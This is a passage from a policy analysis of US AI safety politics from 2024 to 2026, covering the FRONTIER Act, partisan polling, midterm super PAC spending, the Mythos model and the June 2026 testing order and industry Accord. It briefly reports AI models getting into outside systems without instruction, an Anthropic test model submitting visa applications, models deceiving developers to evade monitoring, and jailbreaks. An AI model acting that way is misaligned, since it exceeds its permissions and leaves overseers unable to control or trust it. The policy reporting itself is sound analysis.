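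The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) kept the 10^26 threshold, the public risk plans and the licensed auditors, but changed which companies would face them. A developer would count as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Licensed auditors would assess only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. The bill also added a requirement to report incidents in which a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

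The important change for the institute was in who would license auditors. The June draft gave that power to the institute's director, but the July bill gives it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. If Congress passed both this bill and H.R. 9363, the institute would have a statute and continue testing models by agreement, while the under secretary would hold the power over companies. This separation might help the institute, since developers share more readily with a laboratory than with a regulator.

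In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), ARI moved from opposition to qualified interest. Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, warned that "the window to get AI policy right is closing". The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It and H.R. 9363 will expire on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first, and anyone reviving them will have to do so in a Democratic-controlled House.

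### Was a statute available in 2024?

Biden promised to seek bipartisan legislation in July 2023, before he signed his executive order, and the Senate bill followed within months of the institute's creation. But the effort arguably started too late in the House, where the counterpart bill appeared ten months after the institute did and eight weeks before a presidential election.

Creating the institute by executive decision probably did little to delay a statute. Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order, and Congress wrote it into law within months. But his party controlled both chambers, whereas Biden needed a Republican House to agree. If Commerce had waited for Congress in 2023, there would most likely have been no institute at all in 2025.

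To pass a law in 2024, supporters would have had to accept a small budget, no regulatory power and perhaps Cruz's language on equity. The administration could have accepted the first two, since the institute already had a small budget and no regulatory power. Cruz's language would have been harder to accept for a president whose executive order had a section on advancing equity. Even with these concessions, a law was far from certain, because supporters still needed floor time in both chambers. The CREATE AI Act failed to get floor time even though it was much easier to argue for.

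A law on those terms would also have protected the wrong thing, because neither codification bill would have kept the requirement to report on very large models.

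## How far AI safety became a partisan cause

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to write the institute into law. In September, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Taken alone, the vote would suggest that AI safety had not become partisan, while Trump's remarks would suggest that it had. What party leaders say about AI, what voters think about it and whom officials are willing to hire or fund have changed at different speeds.

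### How a party cue works

Partisan coding occurs when a position comes to mark its holder as belonging to one party. It happens most easily on subjects that most people have no reason to study. Few voters could say whether 10^26 operations is a sensible threshold for reporting on an AI model, but most know which party they trust, and when its leader takes a side they can adopt the same position.

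The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how political leaders shape public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People who follow politics hear what leaders say and accept the messages that fit their loyalties. The public tends to move with leaders when both parties agree, but when leaders split, their supporters split too, and the most attentive supporters move furthest.

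In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed liberal and conservative students a welfare proposal that was either generous or harsh. When he told them which party backed it, most followed their own party almost regardless of what the proposal said. They still believed they had judged it on its details.

When a position becomes associated with one party, holding it also carries political and professional risks. A politician who departs from their party's position risks a primary challenge, and an expert who has worked for an organization associated with the other side starts to look like an opponent. This can happen even if nobody has changed their mind about the technology, and the technical work, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, is the same under either party.

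### The cues from 2023 to 2025

Biden's order was easy for his opponents to attack because it combined the testing of dangerous models with equity and civil rights. Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office, and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, while campaigning in Iowa about five weeks after Biden signed it, which was too soon for anyone to have judged the order by its results.

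The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. It called the order dangerous and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place, the platform supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". It did not mention testing models for weapons risks or reports on large models.

Senator Ted Cruz was the main objector to the 2024 bill to codify the institute. In November 2024 he also asked the Attorney General to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, should have registered as a foreign agent because of its work on American AI policy. Trump had won the election by then, and Cruz was about to chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

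Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute.

In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that required agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. The same day, he published the action plan that directed the renamed institute to test frontier models for national security risks. The administration evidently saw no contradiction between attacking "woke AI" and testing AI for security risks.

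### The conservative case

The censorship argument is about who gets to define harm. A government that can make developers test their models for bias or misinformation can influence which answers the public reads, and it needs to pressure only a handful of companies. Many conservatives thought this had already happened when Biden officials pressed social networks to remove posts about COVID-19. Trump's July 2025 order gave the example of a major AI model that had changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them.

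This is a serious objection to parts of what Biden built. He told agencies to act against discrimination by AI, and the institute worked on authenticating AI-generated content, which can come close to deciding what people should believe. The objection is weak against testing whether a model can help make a pathogen. It also applies to Trump's own remedy, which used federal purchasing to influence what models tell people, although his order covered only the models that agencies buy.

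The capture argument is that large AI developers gain if they can frighten legislators into regulating everyone, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large company as for a small one. A large company can easily afford a legal team and a testing programme, but the expense may put a start-up out of business. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the technology. Sacks also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

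Incumbents do sometimes want regulation because it holds back smaller rivals, and even if Anthropic was sincere, its proposals could still have hurt them. But the reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have covered only a few companies and cost them very little, so it was unlikely to drive start-ups out of business. The argument is stronger against licensing, or against differing state rules that a small company would have to track.

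Trump has since made it harder to defend the claim that big AI companies want regulation to entrench themselves. In September 2026 he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). If the rules would bankrupt these companies, they would not entrench them. A critic can believe that some rules would bankrupt the companies and others would entrench them, but then has to say which rules would have which effect.

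The third objection is that the United States would lose to China. American rules bind American developers, so a slowdown at home would give the lead to a rival that had agreed to no limits, and that rival might then set the terms for everyone else. This is a good reason to be wary of a unilateral pause, but a much weaker argument against testing, which takes days or weeks and which the institute has used to find weaknesses in Chinese models.

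Voters seem unconvinced that AI must be developed quickly. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters, published in December 2025, in which eight in ten favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks and two in ten favored developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

### Trump's autumn of 2026

Until September 2026 the cues had mostly concerned Biden, bias and regulation. On 14 September Trump attacked the belief that advanced AI might be dangerous at all. AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer, and he was responding to calls by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk for more oversight. Trump wrote that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", and compared people asking for guardrails to those who had warned about climate change.

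Basu notes that Trump also grouped AI fears with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Sacks had made that comparison easier by describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. This is close to a textbook partisan cue, since Sacks was telling Republicans who is behind the worry and what kind of people believe it.

Trump soon softened his position. By the end of the month he had signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force. In early November, Reuters reported him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

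The president's statements differ a lot in tone, and some of the shifts probably reflect his irritation with particular people at the time. They are more consistent about who should be in charge. In his September posts he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A president who believes that can accept tests, task forces and promises that he controls, and still oppose a law that would bind him and his successors. The institute is therefore useful to the White House, but has no assurance that it will remain so.

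### What voters think

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats when Biden signed his order. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, but the parties were level by June 2025, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025).

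Both parties contributed to the change. Republican concern fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, which is consistent with Republicans taking their cue from Trump or relaxing once their party was in office. Democratic concern had been rising since 2021, when it was 31%. Most of that rise happened under Biden, so hostility to Trump cannot explain it.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023, before Biden's order could have had much effect on opinion. Republican officials already supported regulation less than Democratic ones, though the two groups held more similar views about AI's effects. The gap in support showed signs of narrowing by 2023, when a majority of the Republicans supported government regulation of AI. Some of the apparent partisan divide over AI is therefore an older disagreement about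 regulating business.

Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 58% of Americans in a 2025 poll wanted strict government regulation of AI, and that Democrats and Republicans were "of one mind", though the researchers had expected the public to be divided too. The poll also found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity.

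Polls from 2026 allow a better test, because several pollsters ran surveys within two weeks of Trump's "hoax" posts. *Trump and AI* (2026) gives results from the two days after the posts. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers the following weekend, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a larger survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre. Three other sources cover the months before and after: Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute reported in the Star-Telegram, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI Policy Institute favours stronger rules and Navigator is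 a progressive project, so their question wording deserves more suspicion than usual.

| Source | Dates and sample | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop | 2023 | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| Anderson and Bishop | 9–15 June 2025, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Axios | Published 5 March 2026 | Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 |
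| Star-Telegram | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Support a formal review before models' wide release | 76% | 64% | +12 |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | Call AI's risks very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| Labow | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Think AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |
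| Navigator Research | Published 21 October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | +13 |

Democrats are now more than 20 points ahead of Republicans in alarm about AI, but the gap is about half that or less on what the government should do. Most Republicans want regulation in every poll that asked. If a survey of 1,007 people includes about 350 from each party, sampling error alone could move the difference between them by around six points, so the seven-point gap on safety and innovation is barely distinguishable from zero.

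There is some sign of a partisan divide in how worried people say they are, but little sign that Republicans stopped wanting rules. In March, 61% of Republicans favoured regulation, and in October, after Trump's posts, 61% wanted more of it, though the two polls asked different questions and were run by different pollsters.

*Trump and AI* also found that 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% were unsure. Republicans seem not to have absorbed the party's position on AI yet, rather than to have rejected it. If so, they could still adopt it after hearing it often enough.

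Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. A New York Times/Siena poll that month gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Only about half of people who identify with a party think it is the better one on AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The parties' supporters disagree more about the environment and about competing with China than about keeping AI under human control, which roughly eight in ten adults consider highly important.

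Trust in the regulator has clearly followed the presidency. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats in a Pew survey of 3,605 adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats were again the more doubtful party in February 2026. Voters can strongly want regulation and still distrust whoever would carry it out, so it is hard for an institute under the president's control to keep either party's support for long.

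Experiments could separate the effect of a leader's words from that of other events in these years, but few have tried to do so for AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closest. It told some participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, to see whether partisans would excuse their own side. Learning about deception increased support for halting AI development but did little to damage the responsible party's reputation. In one group of 1,477 people, who liked Republicans far more than Democrats, about 41% agreed that developers should stop work on powerful AI immediately. The experiment varied which party used AI deceptively, not which party opposed regulation, so it cannot show how much a Trump post moves Republican opinion.

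### Republicans who wanted rules

Some Republican politicians supported AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed limit on state AI laws, against the wishes of Cruz and the White House. That September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that went further than Biden's order by requiring developers to put their most advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before deployment.

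Outside Congress, the dissent came from further to the right. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes the backlash against AI as creating unlikely allies, including Sanders, a socialist senator, and Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

These Republicans want different things. Populists such as Bannon distrust the AI companies and fear for people's jobs. Obernolte, Babin and Budd, the institute's Republican defenders in Congress, talk more about security, standards and China. A bill that satisfies one group may do little for the other. But Republicans keep sponsoring bills to advance AI safety, so it is hard to call it a Democratic cause.

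### Money in the 2026 midterms

The super PACs that fought over AI in 2026 also tried to keep it from becoming a one-party issue. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two main networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Its biggest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic.

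(The donors are awkward for the capture argument. A leader of one of the largest developers paid to stop the rules that supposedly protect large developers. Andreessen and Horowitz fit it better, since their firm invests in start-ups.)

The two networks fought hardest over New York's 12th District, where Democrats were choosing their candidate for the House. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's frontier safety law, had about $15 million of support from Public First, while Leading the Future put over $8.1 million into opposing him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may therefore have helped defeat a well-known advocate without changing the position of the district's next representative.

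Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The most expensive was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The Democrats Public First backed won, but its Republicans lost, except for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

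Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, so this is weak evidence of what voters thought about AI policy. Gage names twelve general-election races in which one or both networks backed a candidate, excluding Leading the Future's safe seats. Republicans won one of them. In Florida's 25th District, the pro-industry network backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by the safety network. Across the twelve races, candidates' parties predicted the winners better than their AI donors did.

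Success rates can also mislead because they include races that the backed candidate was already expected to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones, which let it advertise a success rate of about 92%. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. An early count of competitive races in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve.

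A third set of groups did try to tie the issue to one party. Tomorrow Together, led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign and another strategist, and Guardrails Alliance, which drew on AI workers and teachers' unions, tried to make taking the industry's money a political liability. Gage records that all eleven of their targets lost, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, so the national swing could help explain their defeats. It cannot help explain the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez.

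How much AI mattered to voters is unclear. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, since a Democrat who disliked AI would probably have voted for a Democrat anyway.

The exit poll also combines two subjects, data centres and AI safety. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) credits anger about them with helping Democrats in key races. But people can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use, its noise or its owner without having an opinion on whether the institute should test models for hacking ability.

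Democrats now have a stronger reason to claim AI safety as their issue. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed guardrails and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. The same series includes an essay by Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, on how his party can help America win the AI race safely. If Democrats succeed in claiming AI safety, they may do more than Trump has to make it partisan, because Republican politicians would then have to share credit with Democrats to support it. But Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the new Democratic majority to split on the issue because so many different kinds of Democrat won.

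### Anthropic and the question of whom to hire

Party leaders already treated AI policy as a partisan issue before the January 2025 reversal, and this helped bring the reversal about. Trump had promised more than a year earlier to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, and his party had put the promise in its platform. At that stage, the partisan objections were to Biden, equity and censorship. After the reversal they extended to the word "safety", and then to a company.

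By 2026 Anthropic was in open conflict with parts of the administration, first with the Pentagon and then, in June, over the export controls on its models. Axios' *They screwed us* quotes an official who complained that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" and said that those who had wanted to give the company another chance now felt betrayed. The administration accused Anthropic of ignoring an executive order on cybersecurity and releasing a model that users could trick into misbehaving. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

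Other complaints were about Anthropic's manners and political allegiance. One person familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences". Officials were also annoyed that it had brought in a cybersecurity expert they considered a "radical Democrat". The same person suggested that a change of attitude might be enough, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

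Anthropic's calls for oversight do not by themselves explain this treatment, because Altman and Musk had also called for oversight by September and the Pentagon had not declared either of their companies a supply chain risk. Unlike those companies, Anthropic had refused the military unrestricted use of its models, and it gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, so officials had grounds for a quarrel unrelated to whether AI is dangerous. Not all officials were hostile. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as openly disdainful of Anthropic, while the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped reopen communication with it after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised concerns about what its models could do to banks.

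The label has most clearly affected hiring. Collin Burns reportedly lost the institute's directorship because he had worked at Anthropic, and press scrutiny of policy fellows funded by safety donors has fed the same kind of suspicion. The administration still wanted the institute's work done, but few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them learned at a handful of companies. If the institute cannot hire from one of those companies, it has to recruit experts from the others on government salaries.

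## Why testing before release returned in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, by then in open conflict with the Pentagon, announced a model that it refused to release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a month the institute had testing agreements with five developers. Within two months Trump had signed an order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models early. He had revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, but his administration was now expanding testing before release, the part of that order AI safety advocates cared about most.

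### What Mythos could do

Anthropic reported that in a few weeks its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One bug, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the model also turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to only about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

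Schneier on Security called the supporting material "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes", and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making its model sound impressive. But the old bugs are hard to dismiss, because people had missed them for decades.

Mythos also worried officials whom earlier warnings had not. A Treasury Secretary could see the danger just by knowing that banks run on the same operating systems as everyone else, whatever his view on whether AI might one day escape human control. Scott Bessent did worry, and *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes his role in White House AI policy after Mythos as "outsized". Anthropic's caution could only delay the danger, since other developers would eventually build models with the same abilities and might sell them to anyone. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), from the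 law firm Arnold & Porter, describes this as the problem that Trump's June order tried to get ahead of.

In July 2025, Fortune expected safety groups to regain influence only after something went wrong. No disaster had happened by April 2026, when a developer's demonstration persuaded people, mostly financial and security officials, to support testing before release.

Mythos was probably not the only cause. In his July 2025 action plan, Trump had already told the institute to test frontier models for national security risks, so some of what followed might have happened without Mythos, though more slowly and with less interest from the Treasury.

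### The May agreements

In early May the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they provide for pre-deployment evaluations and other research. The institute could also assess models after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in effect, but Commerce had renegotiated them to fit the action plan and Lutnick's instructions to the institute.

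The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering a stronger policy, possibly government clearance of new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts that some officials had publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a medicine at all, which is far more power than any draft of the order would have given the government over AI models.

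### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying in. David Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, had called him that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Sacks passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to impede the American lead. One source said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

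Trump's supporters were divided. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Bessent was reportedly among the administration officials who wanted the order signed.

Trump signed it on 2 June, twelve days late. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The main known change cut the period of government access from a reported 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the shorter period and with keeping the scheme voluntary when some wanted it compulsory. It also says he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. The leaked draft already contained that clause,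 so they must have won it before the cancellation or defended it afterwards.

The shorter period may have made the scheme easier to run. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each model spent 90 days with the government, testers would be testing six at a time. At 30 days each, they would be testing two at a time, though they would have to test each one faster.

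### How the June order works

The order is titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
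2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

This is close to what Anthropic had done by itself with Project Glasswing, except that the government now gets access first and helps choose who gets it next. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that officials who help choose the partners in the fourth step can favor some companies over others, and that companies outside the group may be less prepared for new attacks.

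Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump may not have given up much by signing it, because the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make companies submit models for vetting. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discuss why in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*. (Ball had been a White House AI adviser under Trump.) Congress could give the executive branch that authority despite the clause.

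Lawyers and scholars drew different conclusions about where the order would lead. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) told clients that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing after the May cancellation, thought voluntary access was "the ceiling" for what this administration would accept. Both views were still tenable in December. By then the administration had added a task force and a set of promises, but no binding rule on developers in general.

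### Export controls on Anthropic

The government did use compulsion against one company. Later in June, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking abilities, and lifted them after about two weeks. Export controls normally require a company to get a government licence before it sends a product or technology abroad, which is a serious restriction for a company that sells online access to customers around the world.

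Section 3(c) did not prevent this. It limits only how Section 3 may be interpreted, and the order's general provisions preserve agencies' existing legal authority. Arnold & Porter had noticed in early June that the order did not specify what would happen to a company that did not take part. Anthropic's experience partly showed what could happen, although the company disputes the administration's charge that it ignored the order.

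The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) observed that a White House committed to deregulation had "not hesitated to take a regulatory approach" to Anthropic. Other developers could conclude that cooperating was safer. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast called the companies' work with the White House "so-called voluntary" and doubted that industry saw it as voluntary. Ball had warned that without settled rules, government access would happen through back channels and be "opaque and essentially lawless". The export controls came after the order, however, so a written framework did not prevent improvised decisions.

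### The Accord of 29 September

The June order dealt with people who might use AI to attack computers. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests without being told to. On 14 September Trump still called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Fifteen days later he and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

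The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the commitments of July 2023, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to outside systems
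- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes what they find

Public companies have their accounts checked in much the same way, but accountants follow standards that their clients didn't write, under laws that penalize fraud. The Accord has no such standards or penalties, although it says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

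*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start". Sacks treated it as nearly settling the matter, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump.

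### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to handle AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

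*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The president's science advisers are to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the group's leaders warned companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They did not say how they would respond to either, and the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

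On 3 December the task force met the six companies and set the Accord's first dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them all.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls |
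| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet and check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

Companies are therefore due to hire their auditors at least a month before they need any standards to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last promise is only to "aim" for a meeting, and the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses the same word. The timetable is still better than in July 2023, when the companies set no dates for most of their promises. By February, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

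### The 2023 and 2026 arrangements compared

| | 2023 and 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Computing power used in training, normally 10^26 operations | Measured hacking ability, above a threshold the NSA sets |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act for reporting; voluntary agreements for testing | The president's general authority over agencies; voluntary agreements and the Accord |
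| Duties on developers | Report training plans, security and test results | None in the order; access for up to 30 days if the company agrees |
| Lead agency | Commerce, with the institute doing the testing | NSA, Treasury and CISA for cyber tests; the institute under its own agreements; the task force for the Accord |
| Publicity | Published thresholds and a draft rule open to comment; confidential company reports | Classified tests and a confidential framework |
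| Penalties | Up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison for wilfully refusing to report | None in the order or the Accord; export controls in one case |

Under Biden's trigger, the government could learn about a model months before anyone could test it, because a company knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts. The NSA can measure hacking ability only once there is a model to test. But Trump's trigger is based directly on what the model can do, while computing power is a poor guide to danger. A developer with better methods can get the same abilities from a smaller run, and some very large models may be harmless.

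The definition of a covered frontier model is based only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count. It would be left to the institute's agreements and the Accord, which are both voluntary.

The 2023 order was legally stronger, at least on paper, because it required companies to hand over information, although Commerce managed only one compulsory survey. Trump's order asks companies for more but does not require any of it. Biden's reporting duty gave the government the results of companies' own tests, whereas the June framework lets officials examine the models directly. The institute already had that kind of access in 2024, but only to two companies' models and only by agreement. Testing was therefore voluntary under both presidents, and compulsory reporting has not returned.

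The public can see less of the testing process than before. Agencies had to design the framework by 1 August, but on 9 September a group of advocates was still asking Trump to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn from them, but there seems to be much less reason to keep the rules for taking part secret.

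### What the institute contributed

Mythos, not the institute, led the White House to care about advanced AI again, through Bessent and the security agencies. But once officials wanted testing, the institute could start immediately.

The institute's most useful assets were probably its two agreements from 2024. Commerce had signed them about ten months after announcing the institute. In 2026 the institute had five agreements about a month after the Mythos announcement, two of them revisions of existing ones. Lawyers for the institute and the companies already had terms for confidentiality, access and the handling of unreleased models. The comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because the first time Commerce also had to hire staff and there was little urgency.

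The institute also had methods from its tests of Chinese models, and its TRAINS taskforce already linked it to the NSA and other agencies. But the institute had comparatively few staff, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that it could review every model likely to arrive in a 90-day period.

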